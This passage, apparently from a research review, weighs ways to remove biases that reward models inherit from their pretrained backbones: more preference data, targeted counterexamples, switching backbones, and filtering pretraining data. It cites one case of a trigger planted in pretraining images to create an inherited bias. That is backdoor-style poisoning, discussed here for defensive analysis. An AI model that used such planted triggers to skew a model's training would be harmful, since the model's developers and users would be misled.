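| Add ordinary preference data | Largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma after about 100,000 pairs | Did not close the gap with Qwen |
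| Add data aimed at the bias | Worked for inherited biases in image classifiers | Requires knowing the bias and choosing a target |
| Filter the pretraining data | No direct test on reward models among these studies | Requires pretraining the backbone again |

Choosing another backbone is the easiest of these to try. Before any reward training, a developer can compare the word probabilities of several open models, as Christian and colleagues did, and avoid a backbone with an unwanted preference. But switching between Gemma and Llama only replaces one preference with another, whereas switching from BERT to RoBERTa reduced reliance on word overlap.

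Filtering pretraining data would address biases at their source, but it is most practical when the cause is easy to find, like the yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted in pretraining images. A general preference for talk of freedom or love probably comes from a huge number of ordinary documents, and removing them could damage the backbone in other ways. Filtering would also leave biases that instruction tuning adds, such as the preference for Tulu's own responses in reward models built on Tulu.

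Targeted preference data looks the most promising for a bias that a developer can name. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed reward models substantially with at most 1,000 counterexamples per feature, far fewer than the 100,000 ordinary pairs in the table. Nobody seems to have tried this on a preference known to come from the backbone. If the results of the image experiments also apply to reward models, it might also require training all of the network's weights, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do.
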